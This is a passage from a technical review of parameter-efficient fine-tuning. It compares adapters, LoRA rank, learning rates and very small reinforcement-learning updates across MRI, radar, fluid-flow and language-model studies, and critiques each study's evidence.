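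They trained g on 400 brain and 400 knee images, froze it, and then trained a new adapter on 100 images of each new organ. On heart images the method reached 37.3 decibels, compared with 34.8 for a similar method without transfer. The gain on prostate images was only 0.4 decibels. When the source data were ordinary photographs, the gains on two MRI datasets were 0.2 and 0.3 decibels.

Little of this improvement came from the adapters. Chen and colleagues added the components of their method one at a time in three tests: a new organ, a new sampling rate and the move from photographs to MRI. Adding only the adapters changed quality by −0.08, +0.22 and +0.03 decibels. The rest came from better starting weights for g and from data augmentation, which creates extra training examples by discarding some of the target measurements. At the new sampling rate, augmentation alone contributed 1.2 of the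 1.6 decibels gained. The method works with 100 target images, but the experiments are weak evidence that freezing g and training h is the reason.

### From photographs to radar

The radar echo from a moving person contains different frequencies depending on how fast each part of the body is moving towards or away from the antenna. A plot of these frequencies against time, called a spectrogram, can be fed to an image network, although it is produced very differently from a photograph.

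Chelouche, Dobias and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Self-Supervised Vision Backbones*, tested how well networks trained on photographs can recognise activities such as walking, sitting down and falling from radar data. They used two sizes of DINOv3, an image network trained without labels. They tested on two radar datasets, MAD, which has ten activities, and Glasgow, which has six. No person appeared in both the training and the test data. The table gives accuracy in percent.

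| Network and retrained part | Share of parameters | MAD | Glasgow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, last layer | Almost none | 73.3 | 86.4 |
| Larger, last layer | Almost none | 74.8 | 87.1 |
| Small, low-rank updates | 3.0% | 97.4 | 92.8 |
| Larger, low-rank updates | 1.5% | 97.6 | 93.9 |
| Small, everything | 100% | 97.9 | 94.0 |

Retraining only the last layer, on frozen features, was clearly inadequate for the ten activities. Two other networks, trained on labelled photographs, did even worse with frozen features, at 63.5% and 67.4%. But with low-rank updates in every layer, the small DINOv3 closed 98% of the gap between retraining its last layer and retraining everything. On Glasgow it closed 84% of the gap.

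So a signal of a new kind does not always require changing most of the weights. Unlike the airfoil study, the paper reports no control with random frozen weights, so it is unclear how much of the accuracy depends on features learned from photographs. The comparison between kinds of pretraining suggests that those features matter, at least when the radar data shift again.

To test this, Chelouche and colleagues adapted the small network to one set of radar data, froze it, and fitted a new last layer on ten labelled examples per activity from another set. The table gives accuracy after three kinds of shift.

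| Part retrained on the first radar data | Older people | New direction of movement | New radar and dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.7 | 38.2 | 63.9 |
| Low-rank updates | 77.5 | 83.6 | 66.9 |
| Everything | 82.1 | 81.4 | 30.9 |

Full fine-tuning did best when only the age group changed. With a new radar and dataset, it fell to 30.9%, close to the 29.4% from always choosing the most common activity. The original features would have given 63.9%. This fits the earlier analysis by Kumar and colleagues, which showed that full fine-tuning can damage features that are still useful in another domain. The low-rank updates avoided this loss but beat the untouched network by only 3 points in that test, so little of the benefit of training on the first radar carried over.

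*CrossEarth-Gate* (2025) reports a similar pattern for labelling the regions of satellite images. Across five pretrained networks, retraining less than 2% of the parameters, chosen by Fisher information, consistently worked better on new domains than leaving the network frozen. The paper attributes the problems of full fine-tuning to overfitting and the loss of general features.

### The number of retrained parameters and their placement

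In the airfoil study, the adapter had a lower error than the retrained decoder in three of the four settings, although the decoder has seven times as many parameters. The differences are too small to rank the two methods, but retraining thirty percentage points more of the network's weights had no visible benefit. A retrained decoder can still use only the information it receives from the frozen half of the network.

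In the radar study, Chelouche and colleagues make a similar comparison between their low-rank updates and SelaFD, an earlier method that trains about 14% of the parameters, in low-rank updates to the attention matrices and additional adapters. On the same kind of small network, pretrained on labelled photographs, SelaFD reached 77.0% for the new direction of movement, while their method reached 81.2% with about a fifth as many trainable parameters. With the new radar and dataset, both reached about 58%.

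Placement alone does not explain this result, because the updates also have a different starting point. Ordinary low-rank updates start from zero, but these start from the largest singular directions of each pretrained matrix, while the rest of the matrix stays frozen. Training therefore acts on the directions in which the matrix has its strongest effect. In a separate test, Chelouche and colleagues found that ordinary updates to all layers did worse than ordinary updates to attention alone, and so did updates to attention alone with the new starting point. Only combining the new starting point with coverage of all layers improved on ordinary updates to attention alone.

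The form of the update can matter as much as its location. In *F-Adapter*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2025) adapted DPOT-H, a billion-parameter network that predicts physical systems, to simulations of three-dimensional fluid flow. They compared low-rank updates with nonlinear adapters, placing both mainly in the layers that process the flow as a sum of spatial frequencies. The table gives the prediction error relative to the size of the flow fields, at two Mach numbers (the ratio of flow speed to the speed of sound).

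| Update | Share of parameters | Error at Mach 1.0 | Error at Mach 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-rank, rank 4 | 0.17% | 0.641 | 0.622 |
| Low-rank, rank 32 | 1.37% | 0.640 | 0.621 |
| Adapter, width 4 | 0.59% | 0.617 | 0.506 |
| Adapter, width 8 | 1.16% | 0.550 | 0.489 |
| Adapter, width 32 | 4.59% | 0.513 | 0.457 |

Using eight times as many low-rank parameters made no difference, but an adapter with fewer parameters than the largest low-rank update was clearly better. When the error stays flat as the retrained part grows, adding more parameters of the same kind is unlikely to help, as with the 997 extra sine coefficients. Even the widest adapter left errors about half the size of the flow fields, so none of these updates solved the problem.

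Zhang and colleagues explain the result with a lower bound on what low-rank updates can express. With a rank-r update in each of K blocks, the worst-case error is at least the (Kr + 1)th singular value of the required weight change. This bound normally falls as r grows, and it cannot rise. It would be consistent with the flat errors only if the required change were spread almost evenly over many more directions than the updates had. A problem in training the low-rank updates would also produce them.

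A direct test in the same paper is inconclusive. Zhang and colleagues took the full weight change for one layer and compared two ways of reproducing its effect. At Mach 1.0, an adapter with 64 hidden units had half the error of the best rank-128 approximation to that change. But they fitted the adapter to the layer's actual inputs and computed the low-rank approximation without using those inputs. The effect of the weight change was a linear function of the inputs, so a low-rank matrix fitted to the same inputs might have done much better.

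Zhang and colleagues use wide adapters for low frequencies, which carry most of the energy in smooth flows, and narrow adapters for high frequencies. They report that this method was more accurate than LoRA and other existing small-part methods on several flow benchmarks while training less than 2% of the parameters.

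## Low-rank updates in language models

Raising the rank of the updates made no difference on those three-dimensional flows. In language models, low-rank updates often match full fine-tuning, but whether they do depends on what the model has to learn and how much data it learns from.

The method grew partly out of research from 2018 and 2020 on intrinsic dimension, the smallest number of random directions in which one can train a network and nearly match the result of training every weight. For fine-tuning language models, this number was tiny compared with the number of weights, so Hu and colleagues reasoned that the change to each weight matrix might have low rank. On GPT-3, updates of rank 1 to 8 to the attention matrices did at least as well as full fine-tuning. But Biderman, Portes and colleagues point out in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) that the tasks in this early research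 were easy for later models.

### Continued pretraining and instruction data

Biderman and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on harder tasks, programming and mathematics, in two ways. Continued pretraining used up to 20 billion tokens (word fragments) of raw Python code or mathematical web pages. Instruction fine-tuning used 73 million tokens of programming questions with answers, or 103 million of mathematical ones. They updated all the weight matrices and searched for the best learning rate for each method. The table gives the best percentage of test problems solved, on HumanEval for programming and GSM8K for mathematics.

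| Training | LoRA, rank 256 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Programming, continued pretraining | 22.4 | 26.3 |
| Mathematics, continued pretraining | 20.3 | 29.3 |
| Programming, instruction data | 49.8 | 49.7 |
| Mathematics, instruction data | 63.4 | 64.2 |

In continued pretraining, the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning widened with more data. Full fine-tuning on 4 billion tokens of code did about as well as LoRA on 20 billion. Continued pretraining is the closer of the two kinds of training to learning new knowledge, although the tests measure problem-solving skill rather than recall of facts.

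Thinking Machines Lab attributes such gaps to the update's limited capacity. Earlier research found that networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, so a rank-256 update to every matrix of Llama-2-7B, with about 640 million parameters, could hold about 1.3 billion bits. The loss on a first pass through a dataset, typically about 1 bit per token, gives an upper limit on the information needed to memorise it. By this measure, the instruction datasets contain about 0.1 billion bits and the Python code about 20 billion, so the update could store the instruction data but not the code. This comparison is rough, because even the whole model could hold only about 13 billion bits, and it does not have to memorise every file to get better at programming.

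Programming needed a higher rank than mathematics. After four passes through the data, rank 64 reached 62.4% in mathematics, close to full fine-tuning. In programming, rank 64 reached 41.7% and rank 16 only 35.8%. Capacity does not explain the difference, since the mathematics instruction set was larger. Biderman and colleagues suggest that mathematical problems in English resemble the pretraining data more than code does.

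An image experiment also suggests that larger domain gaps need higher rank. Zhang, Wang and Gu (2025), in *Beyond Low-Rank Tuning*, adapted a vision transformer with one labelled image per class. Rank hardly mattered for ordinary photographs, but accuracy on medical and satellite images rose with rank. However, they updated only attention matrices, so a higher rank may have made up for the frozen feed-forward layers. They also describe using a single initial learning rate for all methods. The result is weak evidence about language models, for which Biderman and colleagues controlled both the choice of layers and the learning rate.

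### Conditions for matching full fine-tuning

*LoRA Without Regret* varied the rank from 1 to 512 on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, with a learning-rate search for every setting. On instruction-following and reasoning data, high-rank updates reduced the loss as fast as full fine-tuning did. Lower-rank updates kept pace at first and then fell behind, and the lower the rank, the sooner this happened. Their loss kept falling, but more slowly, so over runs of this length, having too few parameters made learning less efficient without producing a distinct error floor.

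The best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times that for full fine-tuning (9.8 times in a fit to 14 models), so a comparison that uses the same rate for both methods handicaps at least one of them. Thinking Machines Lab has no adequate theoretical explanation for this ratio. The update also has to cover the feed-forward layers, because updating them worked better than updating the attention layers, even on small datasets. On 10,000 reasoning examples, LoRA's performance fell more than full fine-tuning's as the batch size grew, whatever LoRA's rank.

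The two studies disagree about how to scale the update. Biderman and colleagues found that rank 256 worked much better when they increased a scaling factor along with the rank. Thinking Machines Lab kept this factor fixed across ranks and could not improve on that choice.

### Learning rate and output format

Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) show in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* how much the learning rate can affect results. They trained two 400-million-parameter models to judge whether a user's prompt is safe. One was an encoder, which reads the whole prompt at once, and the other was a decoder, which reads from left to right and can write text. Both were trained on 29,095 prompts, and LoRA used rank 16 in every linear layer. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the safe and unsafe classes and over 9 to 15 runs.

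| Model and output | Learning rates | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, classification layer | Preset | 82.6 | 84.6 |
| Encoder, classification layer | Tuned | 84.4 | 84.1 |
| Decoder, classification layer | Preset | 78.0 | 80.8 |
| Decoder, written verdict | Preset | 78.7 | 81.3 |
| Decoder, verdict and reason | Preset | 82.7 | 82.6 |

At the preset learning rates, full fine-tuning led by 2 to 3 points whenever the models trained on labels alone. Alderete and colleagues then used separate validation data to choose the best of six learning rates for each method on the encoder, and the lead disappeared. The best rates were a quarter of the preset ones for both methods, so both pairs had the recommended ratio of ten to one. But the comparison at the preset rates was still unfair to LoRA, which was much more sensitive to the learning rate. At its preset rate, LoRA lost 3.4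 points on the validation data, while full fine-tuning lost only 0.2.

Changing the output format changed the gap between the methods by only 0.1 points, less than the researchers expected. They had thought that writing a verdict would be harder for a low-rank update than training a new two-way classification layer, because the decoder has to produce the verdict through a frozen output layer with about 50,000 possible tokens.

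Training the decoder to write a one-sentence reason after its verdict raised accuracy by 4.0 points for LoRA and 1.3 for full fine-tuning, even though the reason comes too late to affect the verdict. A fixed sentence of the same length gave no gain. Reasons written for other prompts with the same label gave 60% of the gain, so part of the benefit comes from matching the reason to the prompt. Some of LoRA's gain may come from its learning rate, which Alderete and colleagues did not tune on the decoder. Halving the rate raised LoRA's accuracy by 1.7 points when the decoder wrote only the verdict.

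In *Reasoning Supervision and Capability Retention in LoRA Domain Adaptation* (2026), Ashkboos, Desai and Ghita used LoRA to train Qwen3-8B to sort financial headlines into 35 types of event. Adding a larger model's reasoning to the training data gave worse results on the headlines than training on the labels alone. This result does not contradict the earlier one, because here the reasoning came before the label, and the task and model also differed.

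### Reinforcement learning with very few parameters

*Tina* (2025) combined LoRA with reinforcement learning to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model to reason. Thinking Machines Lab found that even rank-1 updates to Llama-3.1-8B matched full fine-tuning on mathematics problems.

The proposed reason is that each reward carries little information. In policy-gradient methods, the update from one of the model's own answers is

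G = S · A,

where S is the gradient of the answer's log-probability and A, the advantage, is the reward minus the average reward for that problem. Given the current model and its training history, S does not depend on which answers the reward function R favours. Everything the update reveals about R must therefore come through A, so

I(G; R) ≤ H(A).

The information that G carries about R can't exceed the entropy of the advantage, which is roughly one bit per answer for a right-or-wrong reward. If the model never answers correctly, the entropy is zero and the model learns nothing. Thinking Machines Lab trained on about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each, which gives at most about 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 update to Llama-3.1-8B has 3 million parameters.

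Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, reduced the update much further. Their method, TinyLoRA, changes a weight matrix W to

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ.

The matrices U, Σ and V contain the two largest singular directions of W, and the Pᵢ are fixed random matrices. Training adjusts only the numbers vᵢ, which many layers can share, so a single number can change the whole network. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests, with the number of trained parameters in brackets.

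| Model | Before training | Smallest update | A few hundred parameters | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 32.7 | 37.1 (16) | 45.0 (252) | 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.3 | 50.1 (13) | 53.2 (196) | 55.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Math | 37.2 | – | 43.7 (196) | 59.5 |

Training just 13 parameters gave the 7-billion-parameter instruction model two thirds of the improvement from full fine-tuning. The mathematics model got less than a third of the improvement from full fine-tuning when 196 parameters were trained, and only 80% when 100,000 were.

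On GSM8K alone, training just 13 parameters raised the 7-billion-parameter instruction model's accuracy from 76% to 91%. Training the same 13 parameters on worked solutions instead reached 83%. The size of the improvement depends on the baseline, though. For the six-test comparison, Morris and colleagues took the model's scores before this training from another paper, which reported 88.2% on GSM8K. From that baseline, the gain was less than 4 points.

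The amount of information in the rewards cannot explain why so few parameters are enough. The GSM8K run used 7,500 problems, with four answers to each and three passes, so the rewards could supply up to 90,000 bits, while thirteen 16-bit parameters hold only 208 bits. The model evidently needed to learn far less than the rewards could have supplied. Morris and colleagues suggest that it already had the necessary knowledge and only had to change its style, for example by writing longer solutions. Llama models needed about ten times as many parameters as Qwen models, whose pretraining data may have included similar problems. All these results are for mathematics.

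The few parameters also have to act in useful directions, as Sehanobish and Lovering's comparison of random and gradient-based choices showed.

Full fine-tuning by reinforcement learning also changes few weights. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after this training and found 68.5% to 96% of the weights unchanged. After ordinary fine-tuning on examples, only 6% to 15% were unchanged. In two cases they repeated the reinforcement learning, training only the weights that had changed the first time, and got nearly the same weights and slightly better test scores. This does not yet save any work, because they had to finish the full run first to find out which weights to train.

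Rounding may account for some of the unchanged weights. The models store weights in a 16-bit format in which a value near 0.01 can change only in steps of about 0.00006, so smaller changes disappear when the model is saved.

Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the small number of changes mainly to training on text close to what the model would write itself. Fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers, without reinforcement learning, left about 90% of its weights unchanged. Training on preferences between unfamiliar texts left less than 8% unchanged, even though each comparison provides only one preference. These results are compatible with the information argument, because a model gets little new information from its own text apart from the reward, but gets some from every token of unfamiliar text. The results also point to a confound in Morris and colleagues' comparison, where the worked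 solutions differed from the model's own answers in both source and kind of feedback.

The changed weights were spread over nearly all the matrices, and the changes had more than 99% of the maximum possible rank. A sparse change can still have full rank, as the 1,000 by 1,000 identity matrix does with only 1,000 non-zero entries. But rank-1 updates can match full fine-tuning in this kind of training, so a high-rank change does not mean that the task requires one.

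### Multi-step procedures

The largest reported failure of LoRA is on customer-service procedures, in which a model has to collect information, choose the right branch and reach a suitable end. In *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank*, Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write conversations that followed flowcharts, then trained models on the conversations without the flowcharts. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on travel booking and, in separate runs, Qwen3-8B on Zoom support and insurance claims.

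Claude also played the customer in 200 test conversations per model and scored each conversation from 1 to 5 on five criteria, such as task success and consistency. GPT-4.1 then scored the same conversations independently. The table shows full fine-tuning's lead over LoRA, averaged over the five criteria.

| Procedure | Steps | Training conversations | Claude, rank 32 | Claude, rank 128 | GPT-4.1, rank 32 | GPT-4.1, rank 128 |
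|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel booking | 14 | 1,912 | 1.94 | 2.25 | 0.84 | 1.29 |
| Zoom support | 14 | 6,264 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Insurance claims | 55 | 2,700 | 2.17 | 1.93 | 0.85 | 0.66 |

Full fine-tuning scored highest on every criterion under both judges, but the size of its lead depended heavily on the judge. For task success on insurance claims, rank-128 LoRA scored 2.10 and full fine-tuning scored 4.47 with Claude as the judge, compared with 3.33 and 4.17 with GPT-4.1. The LoRA models for travel booking finished at least 95% of their conversations, but often by skipping steps or ending too early.

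Dennis and colleagues report that the gap was largest for the most complex procedure, insurance claims. At rank 128, however, it was larger for travel booking, which had the smaller model and the fewest training conversations. The gap was smallest for Zoom support, which had the most training conversations.

The updates covered every linear layer, so layer coverage does not explain the failure. Limited capacity probably does not explain it either, because even the rank-16 update had 13 million parameters, while the whole set of travel conversations would contain 1.9 million tokens if each had 1,000.

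Overfitting is a more plausible cause. In travel booking, LoRA's loss on held-out conversations was lowest after the third pass through the data and then rose, but training continued for 20 passes. For full fine-tuning, Dennis and colleagues kept the version with the lowest held-out loss, but they don't describe doing the same for LoRA. If they tested the final LoRA models, overfitting could explain much of the gap, as well as the lower scores at higher ranks in travel booking.

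They also used only one learning rate for LoRA, the same rate that was four times too high for the encoder in the prompt-safety study. They argue that another rate would not help because LoRA had already converged and begun to overfit. But overfitting at one rate does not show how well the model would do at a lower one.

Dennis and colleagues argue that LoRA has a structural limit, mainly because full fine-tuning changed the weights in many directions. The average effective rank of the changes was between 761 and 1,026, and the best rank-128 approximation captured only 43% to 51% of their squared size. They conclude that no learning rate or optimiser could overcome this limit. This does not follow, because the calculation only limits how closely LoRA can copy one particular set of weights, and other weights might perform equally well. Biderman and colleagues also found high-rank changes,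 but noted that adding slight random noise to a matrix gives a similar spectrum and that a low-rank solution might still exist.

The rank-32 update for travel booking predicted held-out conversations better than full fine-tuning did, with a loss of 0.81 compared with 0.89. Dennis and colleagues take this as a sign that LoRA learned surface patterns without the procedure. A model can have a low loss and still behave poorly, because the loss is computed on replies that follow correct earlier turns, while in the test the model has to continue from its own mistakes. But the lowest loss came after three passes, and the test scores may come from a much later version of the model. Testing the version from the third pass, after a learning-rate search, would show how much of the gap in test scores is due to rank.

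### Behaviour outside the target domain

Biderman and colleagues measured forgetting by the average score on three tests of common sense and school science. After continued pretraining on code, the rank-256 model scored 61.7% and the fully fine-tuned model 54.5%. After training on programming instructions, the rank-64 model scored 50.9% and the fully fine-tuned model 41.4%. After training on mathematics, the rank-256 models forgot nearly as much as the fully fine-tuned ones, with scores differing by less than 1 point.

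A model that learns less can be expected to forget less, so forgetting is best compared between models that do equally well on the target. In training on programming instructions, low-rank updates of rank 256 matched full fine-tuning and forgot less. On mathematics instructions, full fine-tuning gave the better trade-off between learning and forgetting.

Yang, Leng and colleagues (2024) found in *S2FT* that LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning outside the target domain. They trained Llama-3-8B on 10,000 mathematics examples and tested it on commonsense reasoning. Training a randomly chosen sparse set of weights worked best, followed by full fine-tuning and then LoRA, even though they had tuned LoRA's settings. Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA gave almost no protection against forgetting when the training data was mathematics, so the two studies conflict less than their conclusions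 suggest.

LoRA gave no protection in the prompt-safety study either. At the preset learning rates, the encoder trained with LoRA wrongly flagged 37.9% of harmless prompts that looked harmful, compared with 27.1% for full fine-tuning. An 8-billion-parameter model that was given instructions but not trained on the task flagged under 3%, although it was less accurate than both encoders on the target data. For the decoder that wrote out its verdict, adding reasons to the training data cut LoRA's false-alarm rate from 66.0% to 29.1%, a bigger change than the difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning in any comparison.

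Ashkboos and colleagues found that LoRA training on headline labels left Qwen3-8B's general abilities close to those of the original model. Four of their five best runs used a low learning rate of 0.00005. But they kept only runs that beat the original model on every test, including those of general ability, so the selection favoured models that seemed to have forgotten nothing. One of the general ability tests has only 198 questions, and the original model's score on it ranged from 48% to 57% over three runs. They also did not fully fine-tune a model for comparison, so their results do not show whether the low rank or the low learning rate preserved these abilities.
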